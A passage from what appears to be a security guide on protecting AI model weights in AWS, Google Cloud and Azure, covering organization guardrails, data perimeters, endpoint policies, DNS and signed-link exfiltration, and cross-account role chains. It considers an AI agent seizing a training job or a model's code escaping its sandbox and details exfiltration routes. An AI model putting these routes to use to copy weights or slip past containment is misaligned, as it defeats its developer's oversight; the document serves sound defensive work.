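The management account's administrator can get past both policies using only permitted actions. When AWS creates a member account through the organization, it normally adds an administrator role that the management account can assume. In the weights account, that role belongs to the account itself, so the SCP still applies to it, but the administrator can detach the SCP first. They can also turn off SCPs for the whole organization, which detaches all of them, and turning SCPs back on restores only FullAWSAccess. The RCP doesn't stop the administrator either, because the management account belongs to the organization and its administrator can also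 detach RCPs. Only tight control of the management account protects against its administrator.

The outside identity could be a contractor whose account somebody added to the bucket policy a year ago. The SCP blocks new grants like this but doesn't remove existing ones, and it doesn't apply to identities in the contractor's account. The RCP applies to the bucket, so it blocks the contractor's request even though the bucket policy and the contractor's own account both allow it.

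An RCP can also restrict access within the organization. The developer could deny checkpoint reads to everyone except a short list of training, evaluation and release roles, which would block a research role that somebody added to the bucket policy by mistake. The list should give each role's full identifier, including the account number. If the account number were a wildcard, an outsider could create a role with the same name in their own account and match the exception.

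A service-linked role is one that AWS creates in a customer's account for a particular service, and only that service can use it. AWS sets the role's permissions, and neither SCPs nor RCPs restrict it. Wiz's *Using Service Control Policies to protect security baselines* gives the example of StackSets, a feature that deploys the same template to many accounts. StackSets uses a service-linked role to create a working role in each account, and an SCP can't prevent that. The working role is an ordinary role, so the SCP above would still stop it from changing a bucket policy. An intruder can't use a service-linked role directly, but could try to reach the weights by instructing the service that uses it. The developer should therefore limit who may configure services that operate across all its accounts.

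The training job is the hardest case because it must read checkpoints. Its role belongs to the organization, so the RCP allows its access, and the SCP on the weights account doesn't apply to a role in the training account. An AI agent that gains control of the job has the same access. Data perimeter conditions that restrict access to particular networks could stop an intruder from using the job's copied credentials elsewhere, but they don't stop the job itself from leaking the data it is allowed to read.

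### Which services and callers the policies cover

AWS changes the limits often, so a year-old guide is likely to be wrong. The table gives the figures from AWS's documentation in the second half of 2026.

| Limit | SCPs | RCPs |
|---|---|---|
| Policies attached to the top of the tree, or to one OU or account | 10 | 5, including the default policy |
| Maximum size of one policy | 10,240 characters | 5,120 characters |
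| Policies in one organization | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Services covered | Nearly all | 62 entries on AWS's list in October |
| Not covered | Management account, service-linked roles, identities outside the organization | Resources in the management account, service-linked roles, keys that AWS manages |

In May, AWS (2026) doubled the SCP limits of 5 policies and 5,120 characters per policy. The guardrail above fits easily, at about 650 characters without white space. The RCP limit is tighter because the default policy uses one of the five places, leaving the developer four. In July, Amazon raised the limit on RCPs per organization from 1,000 to 2,000. Classmethod's *AWS Organizations' RCP Quota Has Doubled, So I Checked the 2,000 Limit* (2026) describes a test that created 2,000 RCPs and got an error on the next one.

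AWS counts only policies attached directly to an account or OU toward its attachment limit, not those inherited from above. OUs can nest five deep, so an account at the bottom of the deepest permitted tree could be subject to 70 SCPs. Anyone trying to explain a refused request would have to search all of them. This became easier in January, when AWS (2026) began naming the responsible policy in many of its error messages.

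The list of services that support RCPs has changed even faster. AWS launched RCPs in November 2024 with five services, including object storage, encryption keys and the service that issues temporary credentials. AWS listed 25 entries in July 2026. Native's *AWS RCP Support by Service*, a guide from a cloud security vendor, counted 44 in August, and the October list in AWS's European documentation has 62. AWS warns that services can differ by region, so a developer should check the list for the regions it uses.

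RCPs now cover the main places where a developer would keep finished weights, along with the registry that holds software images. The October list omits EC2, whose disks may hold checkpoints during a run, and Amazon's FSx file systems, which many clusters use for fast shared storage. An RCP can't stop an outside account from using a disk snapshot that someone has shared with it, so the developer has to forbid the sharing with an SCP. The list also omits SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and hosting models, and Bedrock, which sells access to models.

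When Amazon adds a service to the list, the developer's existing policies don't automatically cover it. Native points out that a statement written for object storage doesn't apply to a database service added later, so someone has to write a new one.

RCPs also don't apply to retiring a grant on an encryption key. A grant is a separate way to give someone permission to use a key, and retiring it removes that permission, so this exemption doesn't help a thief. A more important gap is that RCPs don't apply to keys that AWS manages, which is another reason to encrypt the weights with the developer's own keys.

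### Locking oneself out

Organization policies that limit an intruder can also block legitimate work across a company. If an administrator removes FullAWSAccess from an OU and attaches only a deny policy, every request from every account below that OU fails. Towards the Cloud describes this as a mistake administrators make when trying to tighten security. For an AI developer, it could stop a training run from saving its checkpoints.

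Rules that limit accounts to approved regions can cause similar trouble. Some services, including the one that manages roles, aren't tied to any one customer region, so the rule blocks them unless it exempts them.

An RCP that blocks every request from outside the organization also stops CloudTrail from writing logs to a bucket, because those requests come from Amazon's service and carry no organization identifier. Native recommends an exception for AWS services acting on behalf of accounts in the same organization.

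If the deployment role in the weights account stops working, nobody in the account can repair the bucket policy, and the second statement of the SCP prevents anyone there from fixing the role. Someone in the management account can still detach the SCP, because SCPs don't apply to that account. This exemption makes the management account an attractive target for attackers, but without it a badly written policy could leave a customer unable to recover without AWS Support.

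AWS strongly recommends testing a policy before attaching it to the organization's root. The developer can put one unimportant account in a test OU, attach the policy there, and then add other accounts a few at a time while checking the logs for refused requests. AWS's *Resource control policy examples* also suggests testing in a separate organization. A copy of the weights account with dummy files would be a better test than an empty sandbox, because it can run the real release program.

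Since July 2026, AWS's policy simulator has also been able to test SCPs, but Towards the Cloud notes that it doesn't evaluate RCPs. According to AWS, the simulator shows whether an SCP allows or denies an action but not which statement did so. A direct test of the logging rule, given in a sample from AWS's collection of guardrails, is to sign in with a role other than the exempt one and try to stop the logs. Testing the ban on leaving the organization this way is unsafe, because the account may actually leave if the SCP is attached to the wrong account.

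### Google Cloud and Azure

AWS's main guardrails cap who can do what. Google Cloud and Azure rely more on rules about how resources may be set up.

| Mechanism | What it caps |
|---|---|
| AWS SCP | What identities in member accounts may do |
| AWS RCP | How anyone may use resources in member accounts |
| AWS declarative policy | How services are configured |
| Google Cloud principal access boundary | Which resources a set of identities may reach |
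| Google Cloud deny policy | Which permissions identities may use on the resources below it |
| Google Cloud organization policy constraint | How resources are configured |
| Azure Policy | How resources are configured |

On Google Cloud, a deny policy comes closest to the guardrail in the worked example. The developer attaches it to the weights project and denies everyone except the deployment identity permission to change bucket policies. Because the policy attaches to the resources, it also covers callers from other organizations, so one deny policy can block much of what an SCP and an RCP block together. Deny policies don't support every permission, so the developer has to check that they support the ones it needs.

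A developer could use a principal access boundary to restrict research identities to the research projects, so that mistakenly granting them access to the weights project would have no effect. The boundary doesn't restrict identities outside the set it covers, so it's a poor defense against an outsider. Google has also begun to treat AI agents as callers with their own identities. According to the *Policy Intelligence release notes*, Google Cloud's troubleshooting tool has covered agents since September 2026 and checks allow policies, deny policies and principal access boundaries for them.

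Organization policy constraints restrict configurations regardless of who requests a change. Administrators can use them to keep buckets from becoming public or to limit which networks may connect to one another. Constraints can also limit changes to allow policies, a feature Google Cloud's *IAM release notes* date to July 2024. With such a constraint on the project that holds the model weights, an administrator could still manage access for approved staff but couldn't grant it to anyone else. Constraints generally check changes as they are made, so a developer should also look for existing grants that the constraints forbid.

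Google Cloud has no equivalent of the exempt management account, but anyone who can edit these policies at the organization level has much the same power.

Azure Policy also restricts how resources can be configured. Administrators assign rules to a management group, and Azure applies them to the subscriptions below it. A rule can block a storage account that is open to the internet or a link between two virtual networks, even when the subscription's Owner makes the request. Azure treats role assignments as resources, so a rule can also limit which roles administrators may assign.

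Azure Policy does not check each attempt to read a file, so it can't stop a researcher whose role already lets her read the weights. Azure's deny assignments can block particular actions for particular identities, but customers can't write them directly the way they write SCPs. They get them through certain features, such as deployment stacks, which manage a group of resources together. A developer on Azure therefore has to limit how many people and programs can access the weights. It also has to remove old role assignments itself, because a new policy that forbids them doesn't cancel the ones already in place.

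## Private endpoints and the data perimeter

Organization guardrails do little to restrict the training job itself, because it has to read checkpoints. A developer can still control which networks the job's credentials work from and which storage the job can write to. Both controls depend on how the training network connects to the provider's services.

### How a closed network reaches storage

AWS offers two kinds of private endpoint for S3, its object storage service. A gateway endpoint adds a route that sends storage traffic from the virtual network directly to S3. AWS's *Gateway endpoints for Amazon S3* explains that the network needs no internet gateway to reach S3 and that Amazon doesn't charge for the endpoint. Only machines inside that virtual network can use the endpoint, and it reaches only buckets in the same region (a geographic group of Amazon data centers).

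An interface endpoint gives the service a private address in one of the developer's subnets. Machines outside the network can also use the endpoint over a private connection, such as a VPN from the office. AWS charges for interface endpoints but not for gateway endpoints. According to AWS's *Gateway endpoints*, gateway endpoints serve only S3 and DynamoDB, a database service, so a closed training network also needs interface endpoints for the software registry, the log service and any other service its jobs call.

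Google Cloud's equivalent, Private Service Connect, creates an internal address that leads to a bundle of Google services. The developer can choose a bundle with nearly all of them, or a smaller one limited to those that Google's perimeter product can protect. On Azure, each Private Link endpoint leads to a single resource, such as one storage account.

### Why an endpoint does not hold data in

An S3 endpoint gives access to the whole service, including other customers' buckets. Wittig (2021), in *Does your VPC endpoint allow access to half of the Internet?*, warned that anyone with access to a virtual network could use its endpoint to copy data to somebody else's bucket. Claranet (2025), an IT services company, gave the same warning about an intruder in a private subnet. A thief can create a bucket in their own AWS account, let the training job write to it and then download the weights,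 even if the training network has no internet route.

An AWS endpoint policy limits who can use an endpoint and what they can reach through it. If the customer doesn't write one, AWS attaches a default that allows every caller to do anything to any resource. The following policy is for an S3 endpoint in the training account of the six-account layout. The account numbers are placeholders for the training account (2222...), the weights account (1111...) and the research account that holds the datasets (5555...).

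```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "TrainingRolesToApprovedAccounts",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": "s3:*",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "aws:PrincipalAccount": "222233334444",
          "aws:ResourceAccount": ["111122223333", "555566667777"]
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

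The endpoint now carries a request only if the caller belongs to the training account and the bucket belongs to one of the two approved accounts. The policy doesn't grant the job any access, so the job's role still needs permission to read or write the files. Jobs may also need buckets that Amazon owns, for example to install Linux packages, and the developer has to add those to the policy by name.

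AWS's *Perimeter overview* warns against checking only that the caller and the bucket belong to the same organization, because a stranger using their own credentials to reach their own bucket would pass. It suggests comparing both with the developer's organization ID instead, but its sample condition is risky in a deny statement. AWS applies a deny only when every test in its condition matches, so this one would block a request only if the caller and the bucket were both outside the organization. It would not stop a training role from writing to a stranger's bucket. The allow statement above avoids this problem because it requires both to belong to the developer's organization.

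An administrator of the training account could replace the endpoint policy or create a second endpoint with the default policy. The developer should therefore use a service control policy (SCP) to reserve those changes for a deployment role. Endpoints for other services need the same care as those for storage, since a job could also write data to an outsider's message queue. According to AWS's *Control access to VPC endpoints using endpoint policies*, some services don't support these policies, and AWS allows full access through their endpoints. It's safer to omit such an endpoint unless the jobs need it.

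A network that sends some traffic through an outbound proxy has another gap. A request to a bucket in a different region doesn't pass through the local endpoint, so the endpoint policy doesn't apply to it (AWS, 2025). In a fully closed network the request fails, but a proxy may forward it. Filtering by destination name may not help. According to Knoll, a cloud consultant, all access to Google's object storage uses one hostname, so a network-level filter can't separate the developer's buckets from a stranger's.

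### The three conditions of a data perimeter

A data perimeter applies these checks across many accounts. AWS defines its goal as a rule, in which ⇒ means "only if" and ∧ means "and":

Access ⇒ trusted identity ∧ trusted resource ∧ expected network

Trusted identities are the roles and users in the customer's own accounts, along with AWS services acting for the customer. Trusted resources are those the customer owns or AWS operates on its behalf. Expected networks are the customer's virtual and office networks, and the networks AWS services use when acting for the customer. Like the guardrails, the perimeter does not itself grant access.

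Policies test these conditions with condition keys, which are facts about a request that AWS supplies when it checks permissions. Each condition needs two rules, because a request can start or end outside the customer's control. AWS assigns the rules to policies as follows.

| Condition | Rule | Policy | Main condition keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted identity | Only trusted identities can access my resources | Resource control policy (RCP) | `aws:PrincipalOrgID`, `aws:SourceOrgID` |
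| Trusted identity | Only trusted identities can use my network | Endpoint policy | `aws:PrincipalOrgID` |
| Trusted resource | My identities can access only trusted resources | SCP | `aws:ResourceOrgID` |
| Trusted resource | My network leads only to trusted resources | Endpoint policy | `aws:ResourceOrgID` |
| Expected network | My identities work only from expected networks | SCP | `aws:SourceIp`, `aws:SourceVpc`, `aws:SourceVpce`, `aws:VpceOrgID` |
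| Expected network | My resources accept requests only from expected networks | RCP | The same four |

The network key `aws:SourceIp` holds the caller's public address and is missing when the request arrives through an endpoint. `aws:SourceVpc` and `aws:SourceVpce` identify the virtual network and the endpoint, and are missing when the request arrives any other way. A rule that accepts both the office and the training network has to work when either kind of key is missing.

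Until 2025, a company with hundreds of virtual networks had to list each one in its policies and update the list whenever somebody added or deleted one. On August 29, AWS (2025) introduced three condition keys that identify the owner of the endpoint instead. `aws:VpceOrgID` gives the owner's organization, `aws:VpceOrgPaths` gives the owner's place in the organization's tree, and `aws:VpceAccount` gives the owner's account. One line in a resource control policy (RCP) can now require every storage request to come through an endpoint that belongs to the organization, and the rule also covers endpoints created later.

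In May 2026, AWS's list of services that supply these keys included object storage, encryption keys and the service that manages roles, but not EC2, SageMaker or the service that issues temporary credentials. A rule that treats a missing key as a foreign network will block every request to an unsupported service, so AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* recommends the older keys for those services. A virtual network's identifier is unique only within a region, so AWS advises checking the region as well when using the older keys. In November 2025, AWS (2025) added a key, `aws:SourceVpcArn`, that includes the region.

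AWS's examples mostly draw the perimeter around the whole organization. This keeps outsiders away from the weights but does not separate research from training, because both have trusted identities and expected networks. A developer can draw smaller perimeters with the same condition keys. An RCP on the weights account could use `aws:VpceAccount` to refuse storage requests that don't come through endpoints owned by the training or evaluation account. AWS's *Use scalable controls to help prevent access from unexpected networks* shows a similar rule for one branch of the organization's tree.

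If the weights account's guardrail forbids virtual networks altogether, the release program in that account has no endpoint to use, and the developer has to exempt the program's role from the network rule. Anyone who steals that role's credentials could then use them from anywhere. Since the release program can read every finished model, it seems better to permit one small virtual network in the weights account, with an endpoint and no other connections.

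### Four requests

The table shows how the conditions apply to four requests that involve a training job.

| Request | Identity trusted? | Resource trusted? | Network expected? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief reads checkpoints from a laptop at home with the job's stolen credentials | Yes | Yes | No | The network rule in an RCP on the weights account blocks it |
| The training job writes weights to a stranger's bucket | Yes | No | Yes | The resource rule in an SCP or the endpoint policy blocks it |
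| Code in the training network uses a stranger's credentials to write to the stranger's bucket | No | No | Yes | Only the endpoint policy blocks it |
| The storage service asks the key service to decrypt a checkpoint for the job | Yes | Yes | Only with an exception | AWS should allow it |

Without a network rule, a request made with stolen credentials looks like the job's own. An SCP on the training account could block it, but AWS recommends applying network rules to identities selectively, because many AWS services use a customer's roles from Amazon's own networks and would stop working. An RCP on the weights account is simpler and covers every caller. The developer should leave the office's addresses off the approved list, so that a stolen credential doesn't work from a compromised laptop on the office network.

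The organization-wide key doesn't stop a thief who uses the training credentials from a machine in the research network, because the endpoints there belong to the same organization. For this case, AWS provides `aws:Ec2InstanceSourceVpc`, a key that identifies the virtual network where a machine received its credentials. An SCP can deny requests in which this key differs from `aws:SourceVpc`. Each service the machine calls then needs an endpoint in the same virtual network, because a request by any other path has no `aws:SourceVpc` to compare. Another key contains the machine's private address, which can tie the credentials to a single machine. Like `aws:Ec2InstanceSourceVpc`, it appears only on credentials that AWS issues to the machine's own role. If Kubernetes gives each job a separate role, the developer needs the account-level rule to protect those credentials.

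**A stranger's bucket.** The thief can write a bucket policy that accepts uploads from anyone, so the job's role can send data there if its permissions cover all buckets. If the role's identity policy names only the approved buckets, AWS refuses the upload. The SCP applies the same restriction to every role in the account, including any that somebody later sets up carelessly. It also stops a thief from using the role to copy files directly to an unapproved bucket, because AWS checks the destination even though the data never enters the training network.

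A general exception to this rule for AWS services would open a path to outside buckets. AWS notes that some of its services write to such buckets with the customer's credentials, and that Athena, a tool for querying stored data, can write to a bucket no matter who owns it. The developer can instead use `aws:CalledVia` to limit the exception to the few services it needs.

A malicious package could bring an attacker's own access key into the training network and use it to upload files to the attacker's bucket, including a checkpoint that the training job had read legitimately. Neither SCPs nor the training role's permissions apply to the attacker's identity, and the developer's RCPs don't apply to the attacker's bucket. To the provider, the upload looks like an ordinary customer saving files to its own storage. The endpoint policy is the only AWS policy under the developer's control that applies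 here, so it is the most important part of the perimeter against hostile code. The default endpoint policy leaves this route open, even if the developer has written its other guardrails carefully.

When a training job reads an encrypted checkpoint, the storage service calls the key service with the job's credentials, but from Amazon's network. A strict network rule on the keys account would block that call and stop the training run. The condition key `aws:ViaAWSService` identifies such requests so that the rule can exempt them. The exception for CloudTrail's log deliveries uses a different condition key, `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService`. Because CloudTrail works for every AWS customer, the developer should also require `aws:SourceOrgID` to match its own organization's ID, so that another customer can't have CloudTrail write to the developer's buckets.

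Bucket replication differs from both because the storage service uses an ordinary role in the customer's account but calls from Amazon's network. The network rule therefore blocks replication unless the developer exempts the role. This block is useful for the weights account, because the SCP in the worked example didn't stop an administrator from setting up replication to another bucket. AWS's samples exempt such roles by tag, which is a label on the role. With that approach, anyone who can add the tag to a role can exempt it from the rule.

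Some actions, such as sharing a disk snapshot with an outside account, can satisfy all three conditions and still expose data to outsiders. The developer still needs the SCP against snapshot sharing, and AWS suggests a similar ban on sharing machine images. It also suggests denying or monitoring log subscriptions, which can send a copy of the logs to another account.

### Perimeters on Google Cloud and Azure

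Google's VPC Service Controls product comes closer to enforcing the data perimeter with a single mechanism. The developer puts projects and virtual networks into a service perimeter and lists the services to restrict. Google then refuses requests to those services that cross the boundary, whatever permissions the caller has, unless an ingress or egress rule allows them. If the storage service is on the list, the perimeter blocks the thief at home, the job writing to a stranger's bucket and the use of a stranger's credentials in the training network, without the developer having to write three types of policy. The developer can also put research and weights in separate perimeters, with narrow rules for moving data between them.

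A service perimeter can also cover some things that need separate treatment on AWS. According to Google Cloud, it can restrict disk snapshots, custom machine images and requests to change firewall rules. It also restricts access to instance metadata through the control plane, which matters because someone could hide small amounts of data in the metadata.

The gaps are mostly in what the perimeter covers. Google Cloud's *Supported products and limitations* lists which products the perimeter supports and points to some service methods it can't control. Native distinguishes services that Google doesn't support from supported services that the developer hasn't added to the restricted list. Traffic to the second kind crosses the boundary as if there were no perimeter, which could easily happen when a research team starts using a new AI service. Google Cloud also warns that someone may be able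 to copy and read metadata without a perimeter check, and recommends controlling that access with permissions.

Google Cloud explains that Cloud Build, its service for turning code into runnable software, normally runs on machines outside the customer's perimeter, even when the project is inside it. A developer whose builds need protected data must either let the build identity through the perimeter or run the builds on private machines. Letting the identity through may also give access to an attacker who can change a build script.

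Azure's network security perimeter covers a narrower set of resources, such as storage accounts and key vaults, which the developer adds individually. Azure blocks public traffic between these resources and anything outside the perimeter unless a rule allows it. Inbound rules can allow address ranges or subscriptions, and outbound rules can allow destination domains. This stops someone at home from reading checkpoints with a stolen login.

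Azure's network security perimeter doesn't cover virtual machines, so it wouldn't stop a training machine from writing to a stranger's storage account. The training network has to prevent that, so it should have no internet route and private endpoints only to approved accounts. A private endpoint can connect to a resource in another company's tenant if the resource's owner approves, so an administrator working with a thief could add one unless an Azure Policy rule forbids it. The perimeter also doesn't check traffic that arrives through private endpoints, so only permissions protect the weights from an intruder on the training network. In transition mode, which Microsoft provides for testing, a request that matches no perimeter rule can still succeed if the resource's own firewall allows it. A developer that never switches to enforced mode may therefore get little protection.

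### Name lookups as a way out

A network without an internet route can still leak data through the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into addresses. Machines on AWS send lookups to a resolver that Amazon provides inside each virtual network. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it queries the domain's name server, even if that server is on the public internet. An attacker who owns example.com can run its name server and read any data a machine puts in a lookup, as in "stolen-data.example.com". The machine never connects to the internet itself, and Amazon's firewall rules for machines don't filter lookups to the resolver.

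One DNS lookup can carry roughly 140 bytes after encoding. Amazon limits each network interface to 1,024 packets a second to the resolver, or about 12 gigabytes a day. A two-terabyte model would take more than five months to leave through one interface, but less than two days through a hundred. A large training cluster has many hundreds of machines, so the size of the weights alone isn't enough protection. Anyone monitoring the lookups would easily notice millions of long, random-looking ones. But a stolen credential fits in a few dozen lookups at most, and the thief can use it from outside unless a network rule prevents it.

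The best defense against data theft through DNS lookups is to have the training network's resolver answer only for an approved list of names. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all offer ways to filter lookups. The list should be short, because a training job mainly needs the names of the provider's services and the cluster's own machines. Blocking known bad domains would do little against a thief who registers a new one.

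Storage requests can also leak data, though on a smaller scale. Some developers let their networks download public files from any bucket without credentials, because software packages often sit in public buckets. A program could then put stolen data in the names of the files it requests from a thief's bucket, and the thief could read those names in the bucket's logs. Developers can prevent this by copying approved packages into their own storage and blocking anonymous downloads from all other buckets.

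### Where the GPU network allows a division

Subnets and firewall rules work well between ordinary machines but are poorly suited to traffic inside a training job. GPUs exchange partial results over a special high-speed network, which each provider connects to the virtual network differently.

On AWS, GPU machines use a device called the Elastic Fabric Adapter. Its high-speed traffic bypasses the operating system and can't cross between virtual networks, so all the machines in a run have to be in the same one. They also need a security group, AWS's term for a set of firewall rules, that allows all traffic between its members, so the developer can't use those rules to limit what one compromised machine sends to the others. The developer can still give each run its own security group, so that machines from two runs in the same virtual network can't exchange this traffic.

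Google Cloud's newer GPU machines have several network interfaces. The GPU interfaces connect to their own virtual network, while storage and management traffic uses another. On Azure, the largest GPU machines use InfiniBand, a separate high-speed network to which the virtual network's firewall rules don't apply. Which machines can communicate over InfiniBand depends on how the customer groups them when creating them.

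On all three clouds, the practical place for a boundary is around a whole run. Training and evaluation don't exchange partial results, so they can have separate virtual networks, each with its own endpoints and endpoint policies. The drawback is that the developer can't move a running machine between virtual networks and has to start it again in the other one.

A single reinforcement learning run can be divided further. During this training, models often write programs that other machines execute, returning the results. These machines don't need the high-speed network, because they exchange only text and small files with the GPU machines. A developer can put them in a virtual network with no storage endpoint, no cloud role and no external DNS lookups, connected to the GPU machines only through a narrow service that passes programs and results. If a model's program takes over one of these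 machines, it gains no credentials and no direct path to the checkpoints.

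## Cross-account roles, shared buckets and keys that join research to production

Separate virtual networks do not stop a researcher who has permission to read files in another account, because the request goes to the provider's control plane. An identity bridge consists only of permissions, such as a role, bucket policy, encryption key or signed link, that let an identity from one zone act in another.

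Cross-account roles, shared buckets and keys are easy to miss because a network diagram can correctly show two isolated zones while researchers in one read files from the other every day. Each grant tends to have a good reason. One lets researchers debug a failed test, and another shares a bucket so that nobody has to copy two terabytes. The harm usually comes from transitive reachability, where several grants together let A reach C through B although nobody intended to connect A to C.

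### Trust policies and chains of roles

A caller needs permission from both accounts to take on a role in another AWS account, as with other cross-account requests. *SkyEye* (2025), a paper on AWS permissions, notes that a trust policy can add conditions, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

Many trust policies name a whole account. As with key policies, AWS then lets that account's administrators choose who can assume the role. An evaluation role that trusts the research account therefore trusts every present and future administrator there. AWS writes a whole account as an identifier ending in "root", which is easy to mistake for the root user. In *The meaning of AWS account principals for policy principals*, a question on AWS's support forum, a customer asked which identities such an entry covered.

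AWS doesn't accept a wildcard for part of a role's name in the list of trusted callers. Teams get around this by trusting the whole account and adding a condition that the caller's role name match a pattern, such as any name that begins with "eval-". Anyone in the research account who can create roles can then create one with a matching name.

Role chaining means using one role to assume another. AWS's *IAM roles* explains that a chained session lasts at most one hour, even if the role's own settings allow up to twelve. But an intruder who still holds the first role can assume the next one again every hour, and if the first role belongs to a compromised machine, Amazon keeps renewing that role's credentials.

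A user who takes on a role in AWS can still use her original credentials. AWS describes her as temporarily giving up her own permissions, but that is true only of requests made with the role's credentials. A thief's program can hold both sets at once, read checkpoints with the evaluation role and save them to a research bucket with the research role. No single identity has permission to do both, so a review that looks for such an identity will miss this route.

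Some paths between roles don't appear in any trust policy. An identity that can start a virtual machine and attach a role to it can use that role by logging in to the machine. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) describes a ready-made AWS policy for buying software on Amazon's marketplace that lets an attacker start a machine with a privileged role and take over the account. An identity that can edit a role's trust policy can also give itself access to the role. A list of who can reach a role therefore has to include everyone who can attach it to a machine or edit its trust policy.

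Google Cloud and Azure have similar paths. On Google Cloud, a person or program can have permission to act as a service account (an identity for software) in another project, and that account may have permission to act as yet another. On Azure, anyone who can attach a managed identity to a machine can use that identity's permissions from the machine.

### Outside companies and the confused deputy

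Developers also create roles for outside companies, such as those that monitor cloud costs or store experiment results. Each company serves many customers from its own AWS account and assumes a role in each customer's account. This creates a risk of the confused deputy problem, in which someone without a permission gets a more privileged party to use it for them.

AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains the problem using a cost-monitoring company as an example. Customer A gives the company the identifier of a role in A's account. Customer B also signs up, but gives the identifier of A's role as if it were B's own. Role identifiers aren't secret, and B may have guessed this one. When B asks for a report, the company takes on A's role, as A's trust policy allows, and shows A's data to B.

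The remedy is an external ID, a value that the company generates for each customer and sends with every request to take on a role. A's trust policy accepts only A's value. If B asks for a report using A's role, the company sends B's value and AWS refuses the request. The value needn't be secret, because B can't choose which one the company sends. NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) describes it as the company's proof to the role's owner that it is acting for the right customer. AWS advises such companies to test each new role and refuse to store one that works without the correct value.

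An external ID doesn't help if an attacker takes over the vendor, because the attacker can then send the correct ID for every customer. The developer can only limit the damage, by keeping vendor roles out of the weights, keys and training accounts and by letting those roles read metrics but not files.

Praetorian, a security company, contrasted AWS's method of giving outside companies access, which involves no shared secret, with the keys that customers used on Google Cloud and Azure. Google and Azure now also accept keyless logins. If a vendor still asks for a key, anyone with a copy of it can use the vendor's access.

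The same problem affects Amazon's own services, which act for every AWS customer. The earlier rule for CloudTrail's log deliveries guards against an outsider who has CloudTrail write to the developer's bucket, but services that read files pose a greater risk to weights. If a bucket policy lets an Amazon service read files without conditions, another customer could have the service fetch them. AWS recommends limiting such a grant to an organization, an account or, most narrowly, one resource. It also offers a resource control policy (RCP) that applies the organization check to every bucket. The sample policy runs this check whenever a request includes a source account, because an attacker's account may not belong to any organization and a check triggered by a source organization would miss it.

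### Logins from pipelines and clusters

Programs outside AWS can take on roles without storing a key. For example, a build pipeline on GitHub obtains a signed token identifying its repository and branch, and AWS exchanges the token for temporary credentials if the role's trust policy accepts them. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), 54 percent of organizations that connect GitHub's pipelines to AWS use only keyless logins, up from 45 percent in 2025. The share was 22 percent on Google Cloud and 5 percent on Azure.

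Moving to keyless login is an improvement because it removes a secret that a thief could copy, but its safety depends on how strictly the trust policy matches the token. For example, a company whose GitHub name is example-lab might want a deployment role to accept only the main branch of one repository.

| Pattern in the trust policy | Who can take on the role |
|---|---|
| `repo:example-lab/deploy:ref:refs/heads/main` | Pipelines on the main branch of the deploy repository |
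| `repo:example-lab/deploy:*` | Pipelines on any branch of that repository, including code that nobody has reviewed |
| `repo:example-lab/*` | Pipelines in any of the company's repositories |
| `repo:example-lab*` | Also an outsider who registers a GitHub name such as example-lab-tools |

With the third pattern, anyone who can create a repository at the company can deploy. The fourth pattern is the same except that it lacks the slash. Datadog measured how many organizations use keyless logins, not how tightly their policies match, so the 54 percent is not the share with safe pipelines.

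Kubernetes clusters can also issue tokens for their jobs. The training role's trust policy should then match both the job's namespace (a named section of the cluster) and its service account. If the policy accepts any namespace, a researcher who can run jobs in just one of them can start a job that takes on the training role.

### Shared storage, links, images and keys

A bucket policy can grant another account access directly, without a role for that account to assume. The grant appears only in the bucket's policy, so a review of the roles in the bucket owner's account will miss it. Read permission exposes the files, and write permission can be just as dangerous because some checkpoint formats can carry code that runs when a program loads the file. If researchers can write to a bucket from which training jobs load checkpoints, they can use such a file to run code under the training role.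 Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, avoid this.

**Signed links.** The holder of a role can create a signed link, a web address that lets anyone who has it download a file for a limited time. ACCEIS, a French security company, tested one on a bucket whose guardrail allowed access only to identities from its own organization. An outsider with no AWS login downloaded the file, because AWS treats a request made with a signed link as coming from the identity that signed it. Rules about the caller's network still apply, so the data perimeter's network rule would have blocked the download. Signing happens on the signer's computer and leaves no record at AWS. A link signed with temporary credentials stops working when they expire, which is within an hour for a chained role.

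**Snapshots and machine images.** An engineer can share a disk snapshot or machine image with another account by adding that account's number to a list. The other account then gets everything on the disk, which for a training machine may include recent checkpoints and cached credentials. A service control policy (SCP) can block such sharing by everyone except one privileged identity, as ACCEIS recommends. If the developer encrypts the disks with its own key, another account also needs permission to use that key before it can open a snapshot.

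**Container registries.** A registry holds the packaged software, called images, that jobs run. Anyone who can add or replace the training cluster's images from the research environment can run programs in training. Registry logins are also valuable to attackers. At DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, Ben-Sasson and Riancho found cluster credentials on a single machine that gave access to customers' secrets, including registry logins, as well as source code and models.

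Grants on AWS encryption keys don't appear in the key policy, so a reviewer has to list them separately. A grant can also allow its holder to create further grants. The developer can't forbid grants outright because machines with encrypted disks rely on them. The key policy can instead allow people to create grants only for AWS services, which keeps the disks working and prevents one engineer from granting another access to the key.

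### A path through four accounts

The following example shows how the six-account layout could easily change over a year. The weights account has two buckets, one for every model and one for copies of recent checkpoints that the weights team shares with evaluators. The team encrypted both buckets with the same key, which is in the keys account. Each arrow means that the identity on the left may use what is on the right.

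```
research role --1--> evaluation role --2--> shared checkpoint bucket
                            |
                            +--------3--> weights key (opens both buckets)
                            |
                            +--------4--> weights bucket
```

| Arrow | What creates it | Account | Why somebody added it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The role's trust policy names the research account | Evaluation | Researchers wanted to debug failed tests |
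| 2 | Policy on the shared bucket | Weights | Evaluators needed copies of checkpoints |
| 3 | Key policy | Keys | Evaluators couldn't open the copies without it |
| 4 | Old statement in the weights bucket's policy | Weights | An early test read the weights directly, and nobody removed the statement |

At first, arrow 4 did no harm, because the evaluation role could not use the key. Then the keys team added arrow 3 so that evaluators could decrypt the shared copies. Because the same key decrypts both buckets, the old statement behind arrow 4 took effect, and every researcher who could assume the evaluation role could read every model.

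Writing →* for "can take on, directly or through a chain", the test for an identity x and a file f is:

x can read f ⇔ there is a role r such that x →* r, r may read f, and r may use the key of f

Here x is the research role and r is the evaluation role. The path works only if the same role has both permissions, because the storage service checks both for the same caller. Removing either permission from r therefore closes the path.

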